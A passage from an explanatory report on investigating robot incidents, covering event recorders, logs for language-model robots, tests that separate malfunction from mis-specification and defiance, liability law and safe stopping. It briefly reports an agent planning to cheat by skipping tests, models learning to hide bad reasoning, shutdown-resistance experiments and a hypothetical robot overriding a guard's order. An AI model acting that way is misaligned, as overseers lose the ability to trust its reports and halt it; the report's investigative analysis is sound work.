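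The inquiry also found that the safety calculations left out reaction time. They showed that a drone at the speed limit would travel 22 metres while falling from its maximum height of 20 metres, but each second of delay could have added another 11 metres.

### An event recorder for robots

Winfield and colleagues want every robot to carry an event recorder, which they call an "ethical black box" because they think it would be unethical not to have one. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, set out a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. Each entry has a date, a time and a checksum, a number calculated from the entry's contents. Entries can include:

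- the position that the program ordered each motor to reach, and the position it actually reached;
- the battery level and the state of the Wi-Fi connection;
- sensor readings, sound clips and camera images;
- the text of commands to the robot and of its replies;
- a code for each decision, with a reason if the robot supplies one.

A gap between the commanded and actual positions can reveal a stuck motor. A halt command in the log shows that the command arrived, which is the first of the four conditions for defiance, but not that the robot registered it.

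Nearly all of these fields are optional, so a recorder could comply with the draft while storing little more than the time. The checksum can reveal accidental damage to an entry, but it is simple enough that anyone who altered the entry could recalculate it.

The suggested timing is also coarse. By default, the recorder stores motor and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds and a camera image every 10. At 1 metre per second, the patrol robot could pass through its gate and reach the spot 4 metres outside before the recorder stored a picture. Once the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. At 36 entries a minute, a recorder with room for 400 would hold only the last 11 minutes. To preserve the record until a guard finds the robot at dawn, the recorder would need far more memory or would have to stop overwriting after an incident.

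A recorder can also record a robot's errors as fact. If the patrol robot works out its position from the wheel counter with the loose wire, the log will wrongly show the robot inside the yard. Camera images or an independent position sensor could expose the error.

### Mock accidents

Winfield's team tested these ideas by staging accidents. In April 2022 volunteers acted out a version of Rose's fall with Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels. Two investigators who did not know the scenario inspected the scene, read the robot's log and interviewed the witnesses. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) reports that the investigators correctly deduced the robot's role, although the testimony was not always reliable.

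*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a later case involving an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer lift things. A warehouse worker called Paul scuffles with a colleague, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then returns to work alone, and a box falls on his face.

The log showed every reading dropping to zero at the time of the second accident. The investigators concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power, and they were right, because the organisers had disconnected it. They were much less sure about the first accident. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul had not used the exoskeleton to push Mike, but an unplanned fault had prevented the recorder from capturing data from the sensors that detect the wearer's muscle signals.

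A row of zeros could also mean that the recorder failed. The team therefore recommends a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot has power and is working. If the heartbeat continues while every reading is zero, the robot is running and the fault is probably in the recording.

The investigators said afterwards that they should have read the log before the interviews, because they would have asked better questions. They also warned that logs are persuasive but record only part of what happened. The trials show that investigators can use such a log, but not how much it adds to an investigation, because no other team investigated the same accidents without one. Neither scenario involved a robot ignoring an order.

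### What a language-model robot's recorder must add

Motor positions and decision codes leave out most of what influences a language-model robot. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend what developers should keep for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers. For a robot, their list would include:

- the developer's standing instructions and the user's messages;
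- the camera images and other information that the model received;
- the model's reasoning text, replies and chosen actions;
- the inputs and outputs of the software around the model, which assembles its prompts and carries out its choices;
- the exact model version and settings, including any random seed (the starting number for its random choices), and a history of recent changes.

Investigators need the images the model received. A separate picture taken a few seconds later might show a person pressing a stop button, even if that person was out of view when the model chose its action.

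The model version matters because investigators may want to rerun the incident, perhaps with a full battery, to see whether the robot makes the same choice. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, points out that the models behind an agent can change without notice.

Investigators who rerun an incident a month later with a model of the same name may therefore be testing a different model. *NovaFabric* also argues that a log anyone can edit is not evidence. This is a good reason to replace the draft standard's simple checksum with one that someone editing the log cannot forge.

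Investigators may also have to act quickly, before records are deleted. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. Privacy is a good reason for such limits, especially when a robot's images come from someone's home. The proposed compromise is to keep complete logs for an initial period, and longer if an incident needs investigation.

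With these records, investigators can look for the stage at which an agent went wrong. Ezell and colleagues distinguish errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution, without implying that the agent has a human-like mind. A robot that keeps walking after an order to stop may have missed the order, misinterpreted it, given it too little weight, or tried to halt and failed. Only the third of these, an error in decision-making, could be defiance.

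### Why reasoning text is imperfect evidence

Investigators don't always have access to reasoning text, which is tempting as evidence because it seems to show a motive. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, counts reasoning as logged only if the system exposes it and the log explicitly records it, so a log of only prompts, replies and actions doesn't qualify.

Designers can instead instruct a model to explain itself. In the system described in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025), the model explains what it perceived and justifies the control signals it plans to send. The system stores these explanations with the signals so that people can check them.

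An agent's written reasoning can reveal its plans. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping tests. But they warn that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. A justification written on request may be even weaker evidence, because it may only be a plausible account of a choice the model would have made anyway.

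Training can make a robot's written reasoning less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that models may learn to hide bad behaviour if developers penalise them for reasoning about it. If a developer penalised a robot for writing "I will ignore the order", the robot might stop writing this but still ignore orders.

Suppose the patrol robot's log contains this line: "The guard wants me to stay inside, but my battery is low, so I will go to the charging point." This is good evidence that the model received the order and connected it with the present situation. It is weaker evidence that the low battery caused the robot to leave. If the text did not mention the order, that would not prove that the robot had missed it.

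### Who investigates

Whether anyone examines this evidence depends largely on where the robot was and whom it hurt. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board had investigated five accidents involving automated vehicles by 2020, according to Winfield and colleagues. NHTSA can investigate too, as it did with Cruise. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration covers workplaces, and 43 entries in its online list of accidents since 1984 mentioned robots. Of those accidents, 29 were fatal. Official coverage was much thinner elsewhere. Winfield and colleagues knew that a security robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall only because the press had reported it.

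In Britain, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigates drone accidents, the Health and Safety Executive regulates workplace safety, and the Care Quality Commission regulates care homes in England. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues doubted that either of the last two had the expertise to investigate a robot incident, and they found no equivalent of the AAIB for robots that work among people.

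The European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. A draft code of practice from 2025 also called for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. These provisions could apply to the developer of a language model that steers a robot, but a company's report on its own product is not an independent inquiry. Some official inquiries are mainly about whether somebody broke the rules. When a 25 kg drone flew away in Latvia in May 2020 and forced the closure of airspace around Riga's airport, the country's civil aviation agency investigated it as an "infringement case".

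In China, local governments investigate workplace accidents, but it is less clear who should investigate when a robot hurts a member of the public. A newspaper discovered this when it asked city offices about the kick in Urumqi.

When a robot leaves a home, hotel or shop and hurts nobody, often no one is required to find out why. Winfield and colleagues note that outside the settings existing regulators cover, the only recourse is the manufacturer, which has the data but also a stake in what an investigation finds. Airlines routinely investigate near misses because a fault that does no harm once may cause an accident later. The vacuum cleaner that left the Cambridge hotel may not have needed a formal inquiry, but "technical glitch" would be a poor explanation if a heavier robot with the same fault rolled into a road.

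## Sorting a case: the tests that separate one cause from another

An investigator who has the patrol robot's logs and can rerun the night's events still has to decide what to check first. The sequence matters because leaving an early question unanswered can make a later test misleading. For example, rerunning the events with the guard's instruction reworded won't explain the robot's behavior if somebody was driving it by remote control.

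### Six questions

1. Was a person steering it? The commands in the event recorder, the radio traffic and the witnesses can help answer this. If someone was steering, the robot did not choose the movement, but it could have been an operator's mistake, a stunt or outside interference. If nobody was, a person could still have changed the map, imitated the satellite signal or talked the robot into leaving.

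2. Did the motors do what the software commanded? If not, a motor, brake or cable failed, or something pushed the robot, and the planner did not choose its path. If they did, the cause could still be a sensor, a program or an instruction. The investigator needs an independent measurement here. With the loose wire described earlier, the wheel counter would have shown the wheels standing still while the robot drove on, so the log would have wrongly implicated the motors.

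3. Did the software follow its specification? The investigator can feed the recorded sensor readings to the same version of the program and compare its choices with the requirements. If a programming error, a corrupted file or a false reading caused a departure, the robot malfunctioned. If the requirements told the robot to decline the order, this was a designed refusal. If the software did what its requirements allowed, the requirements may be wrong. An intact learned policy that departs from them may be defiant, so this question alone cannot settle the matter.

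4. Was the instruction received and clear? A robot cannot defy an order that never reached it, or one that its program would not read until the walk was over. If the order arrived but had two reasonable meanings, mis-specification becomes likelier. A clear order that reached the model leaves defiance open, but the model may still have misunderstood it.

5. Does the behaviour recur in replay? If a second robot with sound hardware does the same thing in the same conditions, a random fault in the first robot is an unlikely cause. A programming error, a bad rule and defiance all remain possible. If the behaviour does not recur, very little follows, because a loose wire, a rare bug and a model's random choices can all produce a single exit.

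6. Does it change when the instruction or the goal changes? The investigator should change one thing at a time. If clearer wording keeps the robot inside, the old wording probably contributed. If the robot stays only when the order gets a higher priority, it was probably weighing the order against something else. If it stays once it no longer needs what lies outside, that need was probably its reason for leaving. If none of these changes has any effect, a habit or a bug is more likely than a choice.

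### Diagnosing the patrol robot

Suppose the patrol robot is a language-model robot. One evening, when the robot's battery is low, a guard types "Stay in the yard tonight". In the morning the guard finds it at a charging point 4 metres outside the gate.

The log contains no steering commands, and the map is the one the maker installed. The camera images and the wheel counter place the robot at the gate at the same time, so the motors and the counter were working. The robot is required to obey guards and to recharge when its battery falls below 20%, but the requirements do not rank these two rules. The guard's order reached the model, but the charging point is labelled "yard charger" on the map, so the model may have treated it as part of the yard. The log has no reasoning text that could settle this.

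The investigator therefore recreates the evening's conditions on a second robot, using the same model version, camera images and battery level. This robot leaves in 18 of 20 trials. When the order is "Do not go through the gate tonight", it leaves in none of 20, though the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. With the original order and a full battery, it leaves in one of 20.

The last result shows that the robot was leaving to charge. It does not separate mis-specification from defiance, because the robot would have gone out to charge whether it misread the order or overrode it. The rewording is better evidence but not conclusive, because "Do not go through the gate" is more forceful as well as clearer. Google DeepMind's reruns of the shutdown test had the same weakness when they changed two things at once.

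A cleaner test would be to rename the charging point "street charger" on the map without changing the guard's sentence. If the robot then stayed, the original name had misled it. If it still left, the name was not the problem, and defiance would be a good deal more likely.

### Putting numbers on it

Before the renaming test, the investigator can estimate how strongly the evidence favours each cause. Suppose, for illustration, that with outside interference ruled out, 70% of such departures are malfunctions, 25% are mis-specified behaviour and 5% are defiance. These are the priors, the probabilities before the reruns.

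The departure recurs with sound hardware and stops when the guard rewords the order. The likelihood of this evidence, meaning the probability of seeing both results given a particular cause, might be 0.02 for a malfunction, because a random fault would not recur on the second robot and few programming errors depend on the guard's wording. It might be 0.6 for mis-specification. For defiance it might be 0.2, because a robot that understood the order and overrode it would usually override a clearer version too.

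Multiplying each prior by its likelihood, and dividing by the total of 0.174, gives the updated probabilities.

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 70% | 0.02 | 0.014 | 8% |
| Mis-specification | 25% | 0.6 | 0.150 | 86% |
| Defiance | 5% | 0.2 | 0.010 | 6% |

So malfunction falls from the likeliest cause to a distant second, while defiance hardly moves. The likelihoods are guesses, however, and other guesses give other answers:

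| Changed assumption | Malfunction | Mis-specification | Defiance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction likelihood 0.1, because both robots may share a bug | 30% | 65% | 4% |
| Defiance likelihood 0.6, because the new wording was also more forceful | 7% | 77% | 15% |
| Mis-specification likelihood 0.2, because rewording seldom cures a bad rule | 19% | 68% | 14% |
| Both of the last two changes | 15% | 53% | 32% |

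Mis-specification remains the most probable cause throughout, but the probability of defiance ranges from 4% to 32%. With these priors, defiance becomes more probable than mis-specification only if the evidence is more than five times as likely under defiance as under mis-specification. The priors are just as open to dispute. If the same model had already avoided shutdown in tests, as the one in Palisade's robot dog did, a 5% prior for defiance would probably be too low.

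### When several causes combine

The calculation treats the three causes as mutually exclusive, but often they are not. Suppose the robot's battery was low only because one of its cells had failed. The robot would have stayed inside if the battery had been sound, because it would not have needed to charge that night, or if a rule had put guards' orders ahead of charging. The malfunction exposed a bad rule, much as the wrong map label exposed a missing rule in the Cruise accident.

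If the owner classifies this case as a malfunction, somebody will replace the cell, but the robot will leave again the next time its battery runs low. If the owner classifies it as a mis-specification, somebody will correct the rule but may leave a failing battery in place. An investigator who suspects mixed causes should therefore estimate separately how likely each one is to have contributed. These estimates need not add up to 100%, because more than one cause can contribute to the same case.

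A security robot's fall into a fountain shows how such a chain can look in practice. On 17 July 2017, a Knightscope K5 rolled down the steps of a fountain at Washington Harbour in Washington, D.C. Photographs of it lying in the water prompted jokes about suicide. Keating (2017), in *The 'suicidal robot' that drowned in a fountain didn't kill itself*, reports that the explanation came from data in the robot's "black box". According to the company's statement in Robitzski's *'Suicidal Robot' Investigation Finds There was 'No Foul Play'*, the wheel-slip detection program failed to detect a skid on loose bricks, which made the drop-detection system unsuitable "for that instance".

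At least four things contributed, if the company is right:

- The bricks were loose.
- The slip program did not detect the skid.
- The drop detector depended on the slip program in some way, when an independent one might have stopped the robot at the top step.
- Nothing physically blocked the way to the steps.

Changing any of these might well have prevented the fall. The slip program malfunctioned if its requirements covered loose brick. If they assumed firm paving, the requirements were incomplete. There was no order for the robot to defy. The second and third items are less certain than the first, because the company was investigating its own product and has not explained how the slip affected the drop detector.

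Such chains seem to be common. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) had experts annotate 41 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The experts listed an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident. They marked each entry as "known" or "potential", and just over half of all entries were only potential, so the number of established causes per incident is probably lower.

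Recording several causes can produce an endless list, since the robot would also not have fallen without gravity, or if nobody had hired it. A workable limit is to include only conditions that somebody could reasonably have changed, where the change would probably have prevented the incident. Long lists can also hide who was mainly responsible. The reporting framework of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, addresses this by distinguishing cases where the AI system was a direct cause from those where it was a contributing factor, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

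Investigators also need to look for causes outside the machine. Ezell and colleagues point to an aviation classification that includes organisational influences and unsafe supervision among the causes of an accident. For the patrol robot, these would include the manager's approval of a map with a misleading name on it.

### Labels in incident databases

Someone looking for robots that disobeyed orders might start with the public incident databases, but their labels divide the causes differently. AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, a set of labels from the research centre CSET, has a field that names three types of failure, with "unknown" for unclear cases:

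- Specification: the system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer, operator or someone similar.
- Robustness: the system operated unsafely because of its environment or the inputs it received.
- Assurance: people could not adequately monitor or control the system while it was running.

"Specification" here is much broader than mis-specification. It covers any behaviour outside W, the set of behaviours people wanted, so it would include a robot that rolls into a road because its axle snapped. "Assurance" is close to loss of control, which is a state, not a cause. There is no separate value for hardware faults or defiance.

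The AI Incident Database labels the K5 in the fountain with all three types. It labels another K5, which knocked down a 16-month-old boy at a Californian shopping centre in July 2016, with only "robustness", according to its page for *Incident 51*. Presumably nobody intended that robot to hit a child, so "specification" should also apply by the field's own definition. Differences like this make it risky to count causes from the labels. Across about 100 incidents, annotators used "specification" 45 times, "robustness" 35 times, "assurance" 16 times and "unknown" 22 times. These add up to 118, so some incidents have more than one label, but the two K5 cases suggest that annotators did not always add a second label when it applied.

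A second set of labels, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, records whether an AI or a human was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release. AI Incident Database's *MIT* counts 416 of 988 incidents as intentional, or 42%. An outcome is intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal, but the goal can be a person's, so this does not mean that AI systems acted on purpose in 42% of cases. The largest group of deliberate misuse in the same list is fraud and manipulation, with 193 incidents, where the intention is usually the fraudster's.

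The intent field would not show whether the patrol robot misread the order or overrode it, either. Leaving the yard was an expected result of its goal of charging, so the labels could be "AI" and "intentional" in both cases. The repository's category closest to defiance, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", includes goal misgeneralisation, which can happen without any order to disobey. The K5 in the fountain is labelled "AI" and "unintentional". Those labels fit Knightscope's account, but they would apply whether a part was broken or a rule was missing.

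Language models assign the MIT labels. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026) reports a pilot study in which two expert reviewers and eight models classified 10 incidents. On cause, intent and timing, every model matched the reviewers' agreed answers more often than the reviewers matched each other. This shows that models can apply the labels about as consistently as people. The labels could still be wrong, because everyone worked from the same written reports, and a reporter's mistake about the cause would mislead them all. The study suggests scoring every category for relevance instead of choosing one, which would suit incidents with mixed causes.

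The OECD's incident monitor shows what happens when the news reports themselves are confused. Three of its entries from May 2025 appear to describe the Unitree H1 that thrashed on a crane:

- OECD's entry on the H1 states that the robot "unexpectedly attacked an engineer", but attributes this to a malfunction and badly tuned algorithms.
- OECD's *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* describes a "rogue" robot "attempting to free itself", and gives the cause as "malfunction or unintended behavior".
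- OECD's *Malfunctioning AI Robots Pose Immediate Safety and Future Employment Risks* attributes the movements to "improper tuning", but also describes robots that "behaved aggressively".

An attack and an attempt to escape both imply a goal, while a malfunction does not. Bad tuning may not even be a malfunction, if the program ran with exactly the settings its engineers specified. It would be a mistake to count these entries as three incidents or as three independent opinions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor groups news articles into events, gives each event the most common classification among its articles, and uses a language model to write the titles and summaries. The word "rogue" may therefore have come from a headline or from the language model, and is no evidence of what the robot was doing.

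The monitor also labels another H1's thrashing in July 2025 a malfunction. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) does not mention the handler's explanation that his team had made a mistake.

Sidhu and colleagues think it can be useful for a database to have several sets of labels, because they answer different questions, such as why an incident happened and what harm it did. They consider conflicting legal definitions a more serious problem, because a legal definition determines what people are obliged to do.

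### What the label changes in law

Lawyers in the United States commonly distinguish manufacturing defects from design defects. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and the maker is liable no matter how careful it was. A product has a design defect if the design itself is unreasonably dangerous, and in many states the injured person has to show that a reasonable, safer design was available.

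This resembles the distinction between malfunction and mis-specification. If a badly soldered wire sends the patrol robot into a cyclist, the cyclist can use the maker's drawings as evidence. If the requirements put the turning point in the wrong place, the cyclist may have to argue about what a better design would have cost. A programming error is harder to classify because it departs from the requirements but appears in every copy of the product. A court could well treat it as a design defect.

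The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), its new Product Liability Directive, covers software as well as physical goods and applies one test to all defects. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". A claimant does not have to say whether the robot broke or did what its designers specified, but must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

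The label can still affect how hard it is to prove a defect. Under Article 10, a court must presume the product was defective if the claimant shows that "an obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The directive does not define "malfunction". The more practical reading is behaviour that anyone could recognise as wrong. Courts could instead take it to mean a departure from the specification, which an injured passer-by will rarely have seen.

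On that reading, the presumption depends more on how the robot looked than on what caused its behaviour. A humanoid that thrashes among customers would probably trigger the presumption, even if it was correctly running a policy meant for a different posture. A patrol robot that drives smoothly through a gate and hits a cyclist might not, even though a wrong rule can be as dangerous as a broken part.

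If the cyclist's claim is plausible, a court can also order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the robot's logs. The court must presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose that evidence, or if the robot did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. It must also presume one if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the cyclist shows that one is likely.

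The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. Proving that the robot followed its program would not be enough, since a program that steers a robot into cyclists is itself unsafe. The directive has no exemption for a robot that chose to disobey. Courts must consider, among other circumstances, the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. A maker may escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries can remove this defence in some cases. Published experiments on shutdown resistance would make that defence harder to use for a robot that ignored an order to stop.

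If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the maker is no less liable to the injured person. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) applies this to a hacker who exploits a vulnerability. But if someone steers a properly working robot into a passer-by, there may be no defect and so no claim under the directive. An injured person's own fault can reduce the compensation, so a customer who pushed the robot first might receive less.

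The directive applies to products that enter the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union corrected that wording in May 2026, and some guides still give a different date. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, for instance, gives "after December 9", which would exclude a robot that first went on sale on the 9th. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, so two identical robots sold a day apart could fall under different rules, even if both hurt someone in 2030.

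Each member state must also write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. According to Mondaq, ten countries had published drafts in June and only Hungary had adopted its law. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by early December. In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on a proposal to treat software and AI systems as products, but Legal 500 notes that the law has not yet changed.

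## Stopping a robot safely, whatever the cause

A guard who sees the patrol robot rolling towards the road has no time to work out whether a wire is loose, a rule is wrong or the robot has overridden an order. Some safeguards work whatever the cause, by halting the robot or keeping it slow enough to do little harm, so the diagnosis can wait.

### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from the manual of a company that makes robot arms, summarises them:

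- Category 0: the power goes off immediately. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* describes this as an uncontrolled stop.
- Category 1: the machine comes to a controlled halt, and then the power goes off.
- Category 2: the machine comes to a controlled halt, and the power stays on.

A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, so the patrol robot coasts unless it has brakes that close when the power fails. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the wheels before the power goes off, so the robot can keep a straight line. A category 2 stop suits a short pause, such as waiting for a van to pass.

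The categories also differ in how much they rely on the control software, which may itself be at fault. Category 0 doesn't rely on it. Category 1 needs it for braking, but a separate timer can cut the power if the robot doesn't brake. With a 2-second delay, a robot that kept moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 3 metres before losing power. After a category 2 stop, a faulty program could start the motors again. For this reason, *Stop Category*, by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, rules out category 2 for emergency stops.

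### Stopping when a signal disappears

The Airspeeder's kill switch worked only if it received a command. A fail-safe stop acts when a signal disappears, so a dead battery or a broken radio also triggers it.

Over a radio link, this signal is usually a heartbeat, a short message that the controller repeats at regular intervals. If no heartbeat arrives within a set time, called the timeout, the robot stops. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes such a system for Spot, the company's four-legged robot. One or more outside computers have to keep checking in. According to the company's *Robot Services*, Spot turns off its motor power if any of them misses a check-in or uses one to withdraw permission to operate.

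Up to version 3.2 of Spot's software, the motors would not start until someone had set up this service. Version 3.3 made it optional, and Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* describes a newer service with its own timeouts, so a buyer has to check which timeouts are active on a particular robot.

A watchdog timer does a similar job inside the robot. It is a countdown that the control software has to keep resetting, perhaps every 50 milliseconds. If the software freezes, the countdown reaches zero and a simple circuit cuts the power or restarts the computer.

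Heartbeats and watchdogs detect missing signals but not bad decisions. A planner that is steering the patrol robot out through the gate can still reset its watchdog on time, and a laptop that sends heartbeats automatically will keep sending them after the guard has gone home. Requiring the guard to hold down a button would solve the second problem, but only for robots that someone watches continuously.

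### Where the geofence has to lie

A robot keeps moving for a while after something goes wrong. If v is its speed, T the delay before it brakes and a its deceleration, the distance it covers is

d = vT + v²/(2a).

Suppose a robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second, has a heartbeat timeout of 0.5 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It travels 0.75 metres before it starts braking and 1.125 metres while braking, or 1.875 metres in all.

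Suppose a small geofence computer sends the heartbeat and stops sending it once the robot crosses a line. If that line ran along the edge of the yard, the robot could stop 1.875 metres outside. The line therefore has to lie at least 1.875 metres inside the edge, which takes away a good deal of the robot's working area in a yard measuring 20 metres by 30.

| Speed (m/s) | Before braking (m) | While braking (m) | Total (m) | Share of the yard inside the line |
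|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 94% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 84% |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.875 | 71% |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 24% |

These figures assume that the robot brakes equally well everywhere and that its position estimate is exact. If wet ground halves the deceleration, the robot needs 3 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. If its position estimate can be wrong by a metre, the line has to move in by another metre.

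At the patrol robot's own limit of 1 metre per second, the line would lie 1 metre inside the gate, exactly where the program makes the robot turn round. Any overshoot would trigger a stop, so the engineers would have to move the turning point further in.

Keeping clear of people takes more room, because they move too. A robot going at 1.5 metres per second needs 2 seconds to stop, including the timeout. In that time, someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres. Counting the robot's own stopping distance, they must be at least 5.1 metres apart when the trouble starts to avoid a collision. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group at the engineering association IEEE, recommends the standard ISO 13855 as a starting point for such calculations.

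### A geofence on a separate computer

A drone's geofence is often part of its autopilot, so one fault can disable both. NASA developed a device called Safeguard to avoid this. insideHPC's *NASA’s Develops SAFEGUARD Safety Net Technology for Drones* (2017) explains that Safeguard depends on neither the autopilot nor the autopilot's satellite positioning. If a drone doesn't turn back as it should at the edge of its permitted area, Safeguard makes it crash before it enters the no-fly zone.

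Safeguard has to act early because a drone keeps moving forwards as it falls. Tech Briefs reports that Safeguard estimates the path the drone would take after losing power. Ignoring air resistance, a drone 45 metres up takes about 3 seconds to reach the ground. At 10 metres per second, it lands about 30 metres further on, so its motors have to stop at least that far before the boundary. Anyone under that stretch is at risk, which is a good reason to try turning the drone back before cutting its motors.

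Stevens and Atkins (2016) describe a geofence module with its own sensors, processor and software, and acknowledge that it would make the aircraft more expensive. Separate sensors are worth the expense because, if the patrol robot's geofence computer used the same wheel counter as its planner, the loose wire would make both wrongly calculate that the robot was inside the yard.

An independent monitor can handle some hazards without ending the mission. Ancel (2024) describes flight tests of a monitor that ran separately from a small drone's autopilot, assessed risks during the flight and carried out contingency measures, either by itself or through the pilot. The drones met several hazards on each flight and continued after dealing with each one. The paper analyses two representative flights, which demonstrate the method but are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

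### Limits on speed and force

Prather and Keller describe two ways factories protect people who work close to robot arms. With speed and separation monitoring, the arm keeps its distance by slowing or stopping as someone approaches. With power and force limiting, the arm may touch people, but not hard enough to hurt them. The force limits apply to someone deliberately working with the arm. Prather and Keller warn against using these limits for a mobile robot that may bump into a passer-by, since nobody would have assessed that risk.

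A speed limit helps regardless of why control was lost, provided that a separate safety controller enforces it. Slowing from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second cuts a robot's kinetic energy to a ninth. For a humanoid weighing 66 kg, the average in the database that Prather and Keller used, it falls from about 74 joules to 8.

But a humanoid also has energy because it is standing up. If it topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, it releases about 450 joules, more than 50 times its kinetic energy when walking slowly, so a speed limit does very little to protect someone it falls on.

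### The safe state depends on the machine

A cart on level ground is usually safe once its power is off. A drone has to land or hover, because it falls without power. A self-driving car may be dangerous whether it stays in its lane or pulls over, as the Cruise accident showed.

Legged robots are even harder to stop safely. Boston Dynamics warns that Spot drops if its motor power is cut abruptly, and recommends a setting in which the robot first tries to stop and sit down. A two-legged robot is less stable and may fall on someone nearby. Locking its joints does not solve the problem, because a locked pose may be unstable, as Prather and Keller point out.

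A humanoid could also crouch or sit before its power goes off, but its sensors, motors and balance software would all have to keep working until it was down, and any of them might be the faulty part. Unlike a cart, a humanoid generally cannot reach a safe state without software.

The best way to stop a robot therefore depends on the circumstances. Cutting the power was the obvious way to stop the H1 that thrashed on its crane in May 2025, because the crane would hold it up. Cutting the power to a 66 kg humanoid beside a customer in a shop could make it fall on them. A reasonable design would try the orderly stop first and cut the power if the robot had not settled within a second or two.

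A robot that recovers its balance can still hurt someone, for example by throwing out an arm to steady itself. Prather and Keller suggest that when a person comes close, the robot should stand still in a pose from which it would fall away from that person. As an illustration, they describe a clear zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, about 1.6 metres for the average humanoid, adjusted for its current movement. In a crowd, the robot may have no safe direction to fall.

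It is also hard to prove that such a robot is safe enough. Engineers normally rate a safety function by its dangerous failures per hour, which works well for a relay. But whether a humanoid regains its balance depends on how hard someone pushed it and what it is standing on, and it can fall even when no part has failed. Prather and Keller found no standard test for this in 2025.

### Standards for robots that must balance

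The main standards for industrial robots leave out balancing machines. MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology, explains that the standard for driverless trucks (ISO 3691-4) excludes them, and that the standard for industrial robots (ISO 10218) does not cover the risks of a robot moving around.

ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill this gap. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, it covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They can have any number of legs, wheels and arms. Carole Franklin, of the American automation association A3, said the standard defines its scope this way because the industry finds it hard to agree on what a humanoid is (ZDNet Korea, 2026).

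The project was approved in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries. By June 2026 it had reached the committee-draft stage, in which committee members comment on the text. Franklin expects the standard to be published around May 2028, after 36 months of work, which she considers quick. DIN's *Robotics* lists a project, begun in March 2026, to adopt it as a German and European standard.

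It will apply only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. The humanoids that kicked people in a Saratov shop and an Urumqi amusement park would both have been outside its scope.

China has moved faster, though mostly with voluntary rules. Sina News reports that the country's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists one of them as GB/T 48317.2—2026, and the prefix GB/T marks a voluntary standard. Beijing Daily calls a maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second near people a safety "red line", but it is only a recommendation. With the timeout and brakes in the example above, a wheeled robot at that speed would stop within 0.375 metres, but a humanoid could still fall on someone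 standing 1.5 metres away.

The same standards require a humanoid to recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds. A heartbeat timeout of 0.5 seconds spans 25 of those calculations, so a humanoid that relied on a remote computer for balance could fall to the floor before the timeout expired.

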